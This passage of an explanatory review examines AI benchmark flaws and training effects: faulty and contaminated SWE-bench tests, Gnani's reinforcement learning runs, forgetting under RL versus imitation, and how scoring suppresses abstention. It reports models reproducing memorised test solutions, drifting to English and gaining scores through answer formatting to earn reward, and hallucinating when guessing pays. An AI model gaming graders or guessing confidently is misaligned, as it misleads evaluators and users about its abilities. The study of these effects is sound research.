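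In a statistical comparison of all pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings of AI systems about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (0.275 compared with 0.138).

BBQ is a test of social bias, but its accuracy scores can also reflect how well a model reasons. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy resemble their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that developers report for commercial models. These developers' reports may therefore provide little information about bias.

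### Tests that reject correct work

Scoring errors can also make a system look worse than it is. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests then check the result.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

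In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked features missing from the description. In one problem, the description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two others. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

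The 59.4% is a share of the audited problems, not of the whole benchmark as The Decoder reported. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. If all 82 are impossible to solve without inside knowledge and the rest are sound, a model without that knowledge can't score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement may have come from faulty tests.

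The problems and their solutions are public, so they could have been in the training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was introduced around version 4.1 of the software. This is contamination, meaning that training data included test questions or their answers.

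To see how widespread contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced some original solutions or details of the problem text from memory. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks. The audit shows that all three models had been trained on some of the problems, but not how many points this added to their scores.

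The Decoder points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in retiring the benchmark, since contamination can make rival models look better. OpenAI did include its own model among the contaminated ones. Outsiders can seldom check claims about contamination. *Position: Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (Zhang et al.) examined 30 models and found that the developers of only nine had published either the training data or figures on how much of it overlapped with test questions.

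OpenAI started its audit from problems that o3 often failed, so the engineers were likely to find tests that rejected correct solutions but not tests that accepted incorrect ones. Finding the second kind requires someone to examine the accepted solutions too.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated review with human supervision found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a separate group of engineers found 249. This time the flaws included tests that checked too little and could accept incomplete work, which the automated review found in 4.1% of tasks and the engineers found in 9.4%.

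The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, a model passes about 587 tasks, but only 531 are sound, even by the lower count of broken tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lax tests can account for about 30 of these. For the others, the model presumably guessed or remembered what the tests required. The benchmark can therefore underrate a model on some tasks and overrate it on others, and the final score doesn't show which effect is larger.

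### Why rankings can be more reliable than scores

Computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that scores may rank models correctly even when the scores themselves are wrong. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken, though fixable. But he thinks critics have to explain why competition over such flawed tests has produced so much progress.

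His main evidence comes from image recognition. For about a decade, researchers competed on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and many also used CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes of tiny images. Models that did better on one generally did better on the other. Researchers then built ImageNot from noisy web images, designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything except size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. But the accuracy figures did not carry over between datasets, even similar ones.

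If 16% of a benchmark's problems are impossible, every model loses roughly the same number of points, so the order stays the same. Contamination distorts a ranking more because it helps some models more than others.

Hardt accepts that this is a problem for language models, whose training data outsiders can't control. He compares it to an exam in which a weaker student may have prepared better, and proposes giving every model the same preparation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first fine-tuning every model on the same examples for each benchmark. The benchmarks' rankings of the models, which had conflicted, then largely agreed.

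After this preparation, the table of scores was also close to rank one, meaning that multiplying one number for each model by one number for each benchmark roughly reproduces the whole table. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result with much less preparation. Each model was trained on a single example from the benchmark and then with reinforcement learning on the remaining questions, after which the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks agreed much better.

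Many language-model leaderboards combine several tasks into one ranking. Hardt notes that the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive the combined ranking becomes to irrelevant changes. For example, adding a few weak models to a popular leaderboard can change the order of the top models.

Hardt's argument is more useful for choosing between models than for detecting a shortfall. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 on mathematics and 30, 20 and 10 on planning. The ranking is the same on both, but the mathematics scores don't show that all three models are bad at planning. Preparing models equally before testing them also measures their potential after extra training, while most people use models as released.

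### Gaps in measurement and gaps in ability

An audit of benchmarks can show that nobody has published a good test of some kind of work, but not that models do that work badly. A model whose launch documents report no legal benchmark may still be good at legal work because of what it learned in pre-training.

Wang and colleagues also looked at how agents performed on the 43 benchmarks, and performance did not closely track how heavily each kind of work was tested. Agents struggled to find and retrieve information, even though getting information is one of the most heavily tested activities. They also struggled to coordinate with others, which few benchmarks test. In software engineering, the most tested field, success fell sharply as tasks required more steps, while agents coped with longer tasks in design. These comparisons are rough because different benchmarks tested different agents.

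To find a gap in ability, researchers have to give models the neglected task. Mineault and colleagues did this on a small scale, asking GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro ten times each to build a web app with three chess puzzles in which the player can win in one move. No model did so reliably. The most common failure was an invalid puzzle, such as a position where it was White's turn although Black was already in check. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, kept producing bad positions after repeated feedback, even though it had loaded a chess library that could have checked them.

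The researchers see this as a failure of self-monitoring, one of the functions that published benchmarks seldom test. A weak grasp of chess positions could explain the invalid puzzles, but not the failure to use the library.

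## What improves and declines outside the reward in training experiments

To find out whether a reward caused a shortfall, researchers have to train a model on that reward and compare it with the version before training. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) did this in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, using a language model from the Indian company Gnani.AI that works in English and eight Indian languages. Gnani trained the model by reinforcement learning on four kinds of automatically graded task, including mathematics. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems in English, rose by 36.07 points. On questions about a supplied passage, which none of the four rewards covered, its score rose by 11.71 points in English but fell by 19.32 points in Indian languages.

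### How GRPO turns scores into training

In the experiment, Gnani trained two branches from the same checkpoint, a copy of the model saved after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning. The released branch is the model Gnani published, and the Indic branch is an unreleased version trained with extra rewards for Indian languages.

Both branches used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek's R1, which favours answers that beat their group's average. In the released branch, the model writes 16 answers to each task. The training software compares each answer's reward with the average of the other 15 and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. The result is the answer's advantage:

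advantage = (reward − average reward of the other answers) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The standard deviation is 0.447. A correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 3/15)/0.447, or about 1.8, and a wrong one has (0 − 4/15)/0.447, or about −0.6. Training makes the words in correct answers more likely and the words in wrong answers less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

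Training makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, including features the grader ignored. If correct answers tend to be in English, training also makes English more likely.

A model learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward, so Gnani's software discarded and replaced such groups. This can change the mix of tasks the model learns from. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026), Gnani's technical report, describes a later run that mixed two sources of reward in a ratio of 70 to 30. The software discarded 35–49% of the groups from the smaller source and none from the larger, so the actual ratio was about 80 to 20.

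### Better scores in English, English answers to Hindi questions

Training rewarded the released branch for correct final answers in mathematics, data in a specified format, the right sequence of tool calls in a simulated office, and correct multiple-choice answers. No reward depended on the language of the answer. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
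| MATH | 48.69 | 84.76 | +36.07 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 38.19 | 65.03 | +26.84 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 51.35 | 61.27 | +9.92 |
| XQuAD-English (questions about a passage) | 67.15 | 78.86 | +11.71 |
| FLORES-IN (translation into Indian languages) | 14.55 | 36.33 | +21.78 |
| XQuAD-Indic (questions about a passage) | 36.51 | 17.19 | −19.32 |
| IndicQA (questions about a passage) | 26.36 | 17.72 | −8.64 |

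In XQuAD, the correct answer is a short string of words from the passage. XQuAD and IndicQA use F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave. An answer that shares no words with the reference scores zero.

Scores improved on 13 of the 17 benchmarks in the main comparison, including several unlike any rewarded task. The XQuAD-Indic score fell. The difficulty of finding an answer in a passage can't explain the fall, because XQuAD-English requires the same skill and uses the same scoring rule. The translation scores also show that the model could still write Indian languages.

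The share of XQuAD-Indic answers in English rose from 8.7% before reinforcement learning to 91.7% afterwards. An English answer to a Hindi question may be right, but it gets almost no credit and may be useless to the person who asked. When Raj and colleagues regraded the answers with a rule that tolerates surrounding prose, F1 changed by at most 0.24 points, so wordy answers weren't the cause. According to the technical report, accuracy roughly doubled among the answers that stayed in the right script. This suggests the model could still read the passages, but those answers may have come from easier questions.

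The rewards may have encouraged the switch. When a group of answers to the same prompt included both scripts, those in the Latin alphabet earned 0.168 more on average. About 95% of this difference came from the data-format and office tasks, in which a model can earn the reward with English field names and commands. In mathematics the difference was only 0.0006. The 0.168 figure leaves out very short answers and drops to 0.066 when they are included. Answers in the two scripts could also differ in length or correctness, so the link between reward and language is plausible but unproven.

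### What the Indic branch recovered and lost

For the Indic branch, Gnani added tasks that ask the model to follow instructions in Indian languages, with the reward

task score + 0.3 × share of words in the right script − 0.3 × repetition.

An answer that meets half of the instructions, entirely in the right script and without repetition, scores 0.8, while the same answer in English scores 0.5. The language term covers only the final answer, so the model could reason in English without a penalty.

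| Test | Released branch | Indic branch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD-Indic (F1) | 17.19 | 50.44 | +33.25 |
| IndicIFEval-ground (following instructions) | 33.05 | 60.00 | +26.95 |
| IFEval-Hindi (following instructions) | 50.59 | 72.29 | +21.70 |
| MATH | 84.76 | 86.76 | +2.00 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 74.38 | 65.42 | −8.96 |
| HMMT February 2025 (competition mathematics) | 60.83 | 50.42 | −10.41 |
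| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.27 | 48.21 | −13.06 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 77.26 | 63.34 | −13.92 |

Averaged over 33 metrics, both branches score 66.12%. Someone who compared only the averages would think that the extra rewards had made no difference.

The Indic branch ended 3.1 points below the starting checkpoint on LiveCodeBench and 7.5 points below it on AIME, although AIME has only 30 problems. Less practice in mathematics and code could explain why the Indic branch gained less than the released branch, but it can't explain why scores fell below the starting checkpoint.

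The language bonus didn't work as intended either. On a translated test of following instructions, the Indic branch's accuracy rose, but the share of its answers in the right script fell from 95.1% to 84.6%. Practice with the new tasks may have helped more than the bonus. In an earlier attempt that used only Indic data and an Indic reward, the model answered even English prompts in Indian scripts, so Gnani kept a pool of English examples, about 10% of the data.

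Training also changed how the Indic branch used tools. In its practice tasks, it made one call, read the result, then made the next. Its accuracy fell close to zero on a test that requires several calls in one message, but rose from 34.0% to 58.0% in multi-turn conversations. When Raj and colleagues gave it another turn, it supplied the missing call in 95 of 96 cases, so it could still choose the right calls but no longer made them together.

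The experiment can't show which change produced which effect, because the branches differed in their tasks, reward terms, English examples, group size and formula for advantages. Each main result also comes from a single training run, and the benchmark scores have no uncertainty intervals. Raj and colleagues write that they tested the checkpoints weeks apart and could not recover the exact versions of the testing software, though an appendix describes the starting checkpoint and released branch as part of a single evaluation.

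The measured gain can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. An earlier comparison by the researchers mistakenly used the wrong starting checkpoint, which made the released branch's gain on AIME look like 40 points. With the right checkpoint, the gain was 1.46 points. Small changes, such as the released branch's 2-point fall on IFEval-Hindi, deserve little weight, but the rise in English answers from 8.7% to 91.7% is too large to dismiss in the same way.

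### How much of the mathematics gain was format

On MATH, the model is expected to put its final answer in a box, using a formatting command that lets the grader find it. The model boxed 55.2% of its answers before reinforcement learning and 91.6% afterwards. Accuracy among boxed answers changed little, from 91.1% to 92.6%. Answers without a box scored 1.5% before and 11.4% afterwards.

These rates reproduce the scores on all 5,000 problems:

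before: 0.552 × 91.1 + 0.448 × 1.5 = 51.0

after: 0.916 × 92.6 + 0.084 × 11.4 = 85.8.

The gain is 34.8 points, slightly less than the headline 36.07, which is an average over seven parts of the test. The change in boxing rate alone would have raised the score by about 0.364 × 91.1, or 33.1 points, which is 95% of the gain. Higher accuracy among boxed answers added 1.4 points, and credit for unboxed answers added 0.3.

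The calculation can't show whether the model learned only to draw boxes. Suppose the model boxed the same 55.2% of answers as before, with the same accuracy, and added boxes for another 36.4% of the problems. About 95% of these newly boxed answers must then be correct. The percentages would be the same whether the model had already solved those problems and left the answers unboxed, or had failed to solve them and learned how during training. Regrading the unboxed answers by their content would distinguish these explanations, but Raj and colleagues have not done this.

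Other scores support the format explanation. Before reinforcement learning, the model already solved 72.9% of the AIME problems, which are generally harder than MATH problems, so it was probably able to solve many more MATH problems than its score of 48.69 suggests.

Better reasoning, rather than better formatting, can also account for most of a gain. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, on mathematics and examined its errors on 500 MATH problems. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 79.8%. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%, and correct solutions with a badly formatted answer fell from 1.8% to 0.6%. The drop in reasoning errors therefore accounted for 7.0 of the 8.2 points gained. Correcting the format added little because the model made few formatting mistakes before training.

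Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. It may only make a model more consistently choose answers it was already likely to give (sharpening). *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared the two by running the same kind of training with two rewards, one based on whether an answer was correct and the other on how probable it was under the starting model. For the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, sharpening peaked at 63.5% on the same 500 problems, close to the 66.8% from rewarding correctness, but fell to 19.6% with further training. On harder competition problems with a newer model, rewarding correctness beat every form of sharpening tested. A correctness reward can therefore do more than sharpen, but it is unclear whether it did so in Gnani's model.

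### Training against a judge that reads the whole answer

The released branch switched to English when trained with rewards that ignored language. A grader that reads the whole answer might prevent such losses. Gnani trained a judge for this purpose, a language model that reads two answers to the same request and scores both. The judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, a test of such judges, compared with 87.3 for a model about nine times its size.

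Gnani then trained the Indic branch to raise the judge's scores. Within 20 steps, F1 on XQuAD-Indic fell from 50.44 to 17.67, even in a version with a bonus for the right script. In the same run, the instruction-following score on IndicIFEval-ground rose from 60.00 to 63.96. Both tests are in Indian languages, so the drop in F1 can't be a general decline in those languages.

The technical report attributes most of the loss to the form of the answers. The model used to return only the words from the passage, but after judge training it put them in a sentence, which typically added 9–17 tokens (words or pieces of words). A correct three-word answer gets an F1 score of 100. With 12 more words around it, only a fifth of the words match the reference, and the score is 33. A person would still find the answer, but software designed to read a bare name or date would not.

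Judge training made the model worse at translation. When the target language was English, the share of its output in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and it often copied the original text instead of translating it.

Raj and colleagues suggest that a judge of helpfulness may favour full sentences over short quotations, but they haven't measured this preference. Gnani's preference labels for Indian languages came from another AI model, and nobody has checked the judge against the preferences of people who speak those languages. In any case, the judge received the whole answer, so the task was no longer unmeasured, but it was scored badly and training still damaged the behaviour.

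Gnani repaired most of the damage with distillation. The judge-trained model wrote answers and learned, without any reward, to match the earlier Indic branch's next-token probabilities more closely at every position. F1 on XQuAD-Indic rose to 47.13, recovering 90% of the loss. None of the 29,988 practice prompts involved finding an answer in a passage, so judge training had probably changed how the model presented answers more than its ability to find them.

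The repaired model kept all of its MMLU-Pro gain from judge training and about three quarters of its gains in code and mathematics. But distillation also changed behaviour that needed no repair, and the model's score on school mathematics in Indian languages fell by 4.8 points.

### Mathematics training that improved other skills

Other experiments have found wider benefits and less damage. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that were strong in mathematics. Most models' gains did not carry over to other subjects, but gains from reinforcement learning carried over better than those from supervised fine-tuning.

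The models also differed in size, data and design, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, one using GRPO with a reward for the correct final answer and another to imitate worked solutions from a larger model.

| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
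| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (recognising false statements) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on all 12 tests, including eight outside mathematics. The copy trained by imitation did almost as well in mathematics but lost much of its ability to follow instructions. When asked to write a resignation email, a model trained by imitation used many words that suit a long calculation, such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively".

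Yin and colleagues varied the training prompts and the reward separately. Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used 5,000 prompts. The conversation score in the table comes from AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to open-ended requests.

| Practice prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Correct final answer | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
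| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics alone raised the code score by 24.4 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. It also raised the conversation score, but to less than half the score from training on chat prompts. General-Reasoner, a model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, still scored lower than the chat-trained model on conversation, at 30.3.

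The reward model and the language model that judged the conversations may rate similar responses highly, which would give the chat-trained model an advantage. But it also led in another conversation test, which adjusted for length and formatting, scoring 77.0 against 62.8 for the model trained on mathematics with an answer checker.

In this experiment, replacing half of the mathematics prompts with chat prompts, while keeping the same reward model, raised the conversation score by 19.7 points and left the mathematics scores almost unchanged. Covering more tasks therefore need not cause losses like those in Gnani's Indic branch.

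### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

In Huan and colleagues' comparison, the imitating copy learned from another model's solutions, while the other copy learned from its own. The difference between the copies could therefore come from the training method or from the source of the solutions. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) investigated which of these matters.

Researchers in one study used reinforcement learning and imitation to train Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, so that they could compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. They then tested the language models on six older benchmarks covering common sense, knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and code. As the new skill improved,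 these scores stayed nearly unchanged with reinforcement learning but dropped with imitation, most sharply in the mathematics experiment.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far training moves the model from its original behaviour. For example, suppose a model has to name an even digit and at first answers 2 with probability 0.4, 4 with probability 0.1 and an odd digit otherwise. Reinforcement learning strengthens the correct answers the model already gives, so it tends towards 2 with probability 0.8 and 4 with probability 0.2. Training it to imitate examples in which the answer is always 4 leads to 4 with probability 1. Both methods make the model always right, but imitation changes it more.

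KL divergence is the usual measure of how much training changes a model's probabilities. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probabilities and the original's, averaged over the new model's answers. It is 0.69 after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after imitation.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the explanation on a small network that labelled pictures of handwritten digits as even or odd, and measured forgetting on pictures of clothes. The KL divergence on the digits, averaged over the old model's answers, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. Changes in the network's weights predicted forgetting much less well.

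When the small network was trained on imitation examples chosen to be as close as possible to its original behaviour, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Staying close to the original answers therefore seems to be what protects old skills. Reinforcement learning does this by default because the model practises on its own output.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports a similar difference for agents trained on household tasks and customer service. On nearly all tests of general knowledge, mathematics and code, those trained by reinforcement learning forgot less than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. However, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) points out that a model trained on tasks one after another may keep its old skills and still perform worse than a model trained on all the tasks together.

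Stable averages can also hide losses on individual problems, even problems of the kind the reward covers. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) describes models that learn to solve some problems during training but start failing others they used to solve. GRPO makes this possible because a problem that the model always solves produces zero advantage, so the reward does nothing to maintain the skill. The paper proposes bringing mastered problems back later and training again on any that the model now gets wrong.

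*Agentic-OPD* (2026) found similar gaps when it trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as an agent in five domains. In every domain, the best checkpoint solved fewer tasks than all the checkpoints solved between them. Luck inflates this gap, because a model that solves a task half the time has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in ten checkpoints, even if it never forgets anything.

### What decides whether transfer helps or harms

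Reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its original behaviour only as far as the reward allows. If answers in the Latin alphabet earn more reward, the closest behaviour with a high reward may include more English. Gnani's results, in which reinforcement learning caused the switch to English, may therefore be consistent with *RL's Razor*, although they seem to contradict it. *RL's Razor* also tested old skills only in English, so its six benchmarks would not have detected a change of language.

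One factor is whether the task outside the reward accepts the kind of answer that the reward encourages. Gnani's released branch improved by 21.81 points on IndicMMLU-Pro, where the questions are in Indian languages but the answers are single letters. It got worse on XQuAD-Indic, which requires written answers in the same languages. Translation fits this pattern less well, because the model had to write in an Indian language and still improved. It may have helped that a translation request names the target language. In a separate check by Raj and colleagues, 20 steps of training raised the share of answers in the right script from 38.4% to 90.5% when the prompt named Hindi, but the share stayed near zero when the prompt only implied it.

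Transfer also depends on the subject a model trains on, and it can differ between the two directions. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models on one of four fields and calculated a guaranteed minimum accuracy on each of the others. The guarantee improved on the original model in nine of the twelve combinations of training and test field. Training on mathematics raised the guarantee in all three other fields, by up to 25.9 points, while training on SQL, a database query language, lowered the guarantee for mathematics by 4 points. The earlier example of a developer dividing training between two tasks used a single number for transfer, but these results suggest that each pair of tasks needs two, one for each direction.

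The starting model probably also matters. Huan and colleagues and Yin and colleagues began with base models, which had not yet been fine-tuned to answer requests. Qwen3-4B-Base scored only 4.3 for conversation, so almost any practice in giving complete answers could help. Shenfeld and colleagues began with a model that already followed instructions, and its other skills stayed level instead of rising. A fine-tuned model benefits less from practice in answering, and it can lose habits it has already learned, such as replying in the user's language.

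## How training affects declining to answer

Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to admit ignorance. Researchers call it abstention when a model says "I don't know", asks for a missing detail or points out that a question has no answer. A reward for correct answers gives the model no reason to abstain. Abstention is convenient to study because researchers can specify the missing reward, add it, and see whether the behaviour comes back.

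### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues argue that they persist partly because of how developers score models.

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns nothing. So answering has the higher average score whenever *p* is above zero, even if the answer is a random guess at someone's birthday.

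Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *L* points and abstaining still earns 0. Answering then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*,

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering pay only above a chosen level of confidence, *t*, the examiner sets *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 90% sure expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points from answering, so it should answer. At 75% it expects 0. At 60% it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in Nature, gives the correct figure. It also shows that giving 0.75 points for abstaining, with no penalty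 for errors, leads to the same decisions.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" may still rank below a fair answer with invented details. The researchers don't think adding more hallucination tests will help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They propose changing the main benchmarks and stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question.

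The derivation shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but not that training produces that behaviour or that a model can judge its own chance of being right.

*TruthRL* (2025) compared two rewards for training a model with GRPO, which scores each response against the average for a group of responses to the same question. The first reward treated every response except a right answer as a failure, so "I don't know" scored the same as an invented answer. When other responses in the group were right, both fell below the average and became less likely. Abstention quickly dropped to nearly zero under this reward. The second reward had three levels and ranked abstaining above a wrong answer, and with it the model kept abstaining on a meaningful share of questions.

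### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix more than 35,000 unanswerable questions with answerable ones. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but leaves out the dog's weight. Others have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on recent events or personal opinion, or don't make clear what the user wants. For mathematics and science, the researchers took questions from existing benchmarks and deleted the information needed to solve them.

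The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A small language model graded the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of well-known mysteries to nearly zero on a medical dataset. Size made almost no difference among Meta's Llama models, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. All these models are now old, but comparisons between versions are still informative.

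To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill was built from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 from Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also did worse on the mathematics and science questions, which their training had emphasised, and often made up the missing information. On questions that did have answers, s1.1 became more accurate.

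These two models are weaker evidence about the effect of rewards than they seem. Both were trained to reason by imitating solutions from other reasoning models, and imitation can damage existing behaviours more than reinforcement learning does, as Huan and colleagues found for following instructions.

Tülu 3 provides a more direct test because this open series of models has a saved checkpoint after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, and then training on pairs of answers with one marked as better, improved abstention on most kinds of question. The last stage, reinforcement learning on verifiable mathematics and instruction-following tasks, reduced it. However, abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before the model received any reward for correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data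 contained few such questions, so scarce data probably explains part of the shortfall.

The reasoning models expressed more doubt in their working than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can detect internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to report it. This suggests that training affected what the models say more than what they can detect. But the doubts in the working were not very reliable, because they also appeared on answerable questions. The s1 models in particular had learned to write "Wait" and criticise themselves at length.

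Raising the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy but not its abstention, which stayed level on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, with little increase in needless refusals, so some of the shortfall comes from how the models are prompted.

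### Adding unanswerable problems to the training data

A cleaner experiment trains one model for correct answers, then repeats the training with abstention included in the reward. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran this experiment on four small open models, using about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They instructed the model in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

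After ordinary training, all four models refused unanswerable questions less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, fell from 30% to 8%. The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions, in which OpenAI's o3-mini had deleted a key fact or introduced a contradiction. For these, only "I don't know" earned the reward.

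The table compares ordinary training with the 10% mixture. SelfAware contains unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Accuracy is the simple average score on five tests of answerable problems, almost all mathematical.

| Model | Refusals on UMWP | Refusals on SelfAware | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
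| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

For the three larger models, adding a small share of unanswerable problems to the data raised abstention by far more than training had lowered it, and reduced accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The smallest model's abstention on mathematics barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its data. When they made up half the data, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

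The reward itself causes some loss of accuracy. Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that a problem is unanswerable, and a 20% chance of solving it if it is answerable. Answering earns 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 on average, while refusing earns 0.3, so the model does better by refusing even though the problem is probably answerable. This fits the results on AMC23, a set of competition problems, where the four models lost between 3 and 10 points. The test has only 40 problems, though, so a loss of 8 points is about three problems. Errors in the data may also have contributed, since about 13% of the rewritten problems that the researchers checked were faulty.

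The models were trained to refuse only in mathematics but also refused unanswerable factual questions, from which Shi and colleagues conclude that they learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The factual test can't distinguish this from blanket refusal, because it contains only unanswerable questions and a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100%. In mathematics, the accuracy scores rule out blanket refusal. To rule it out for factual questions, one would have to ask the same models answerable questions too, such as what the capital of France is.

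Recognising that a problem is faulty is also different from recognising that one doesn't know the answer. On solvable problems, this experiment gave wrong answers and "I don't know" the same reward of 0, as ordinary training does.

### Rewarding "I don't know" on answerable questions

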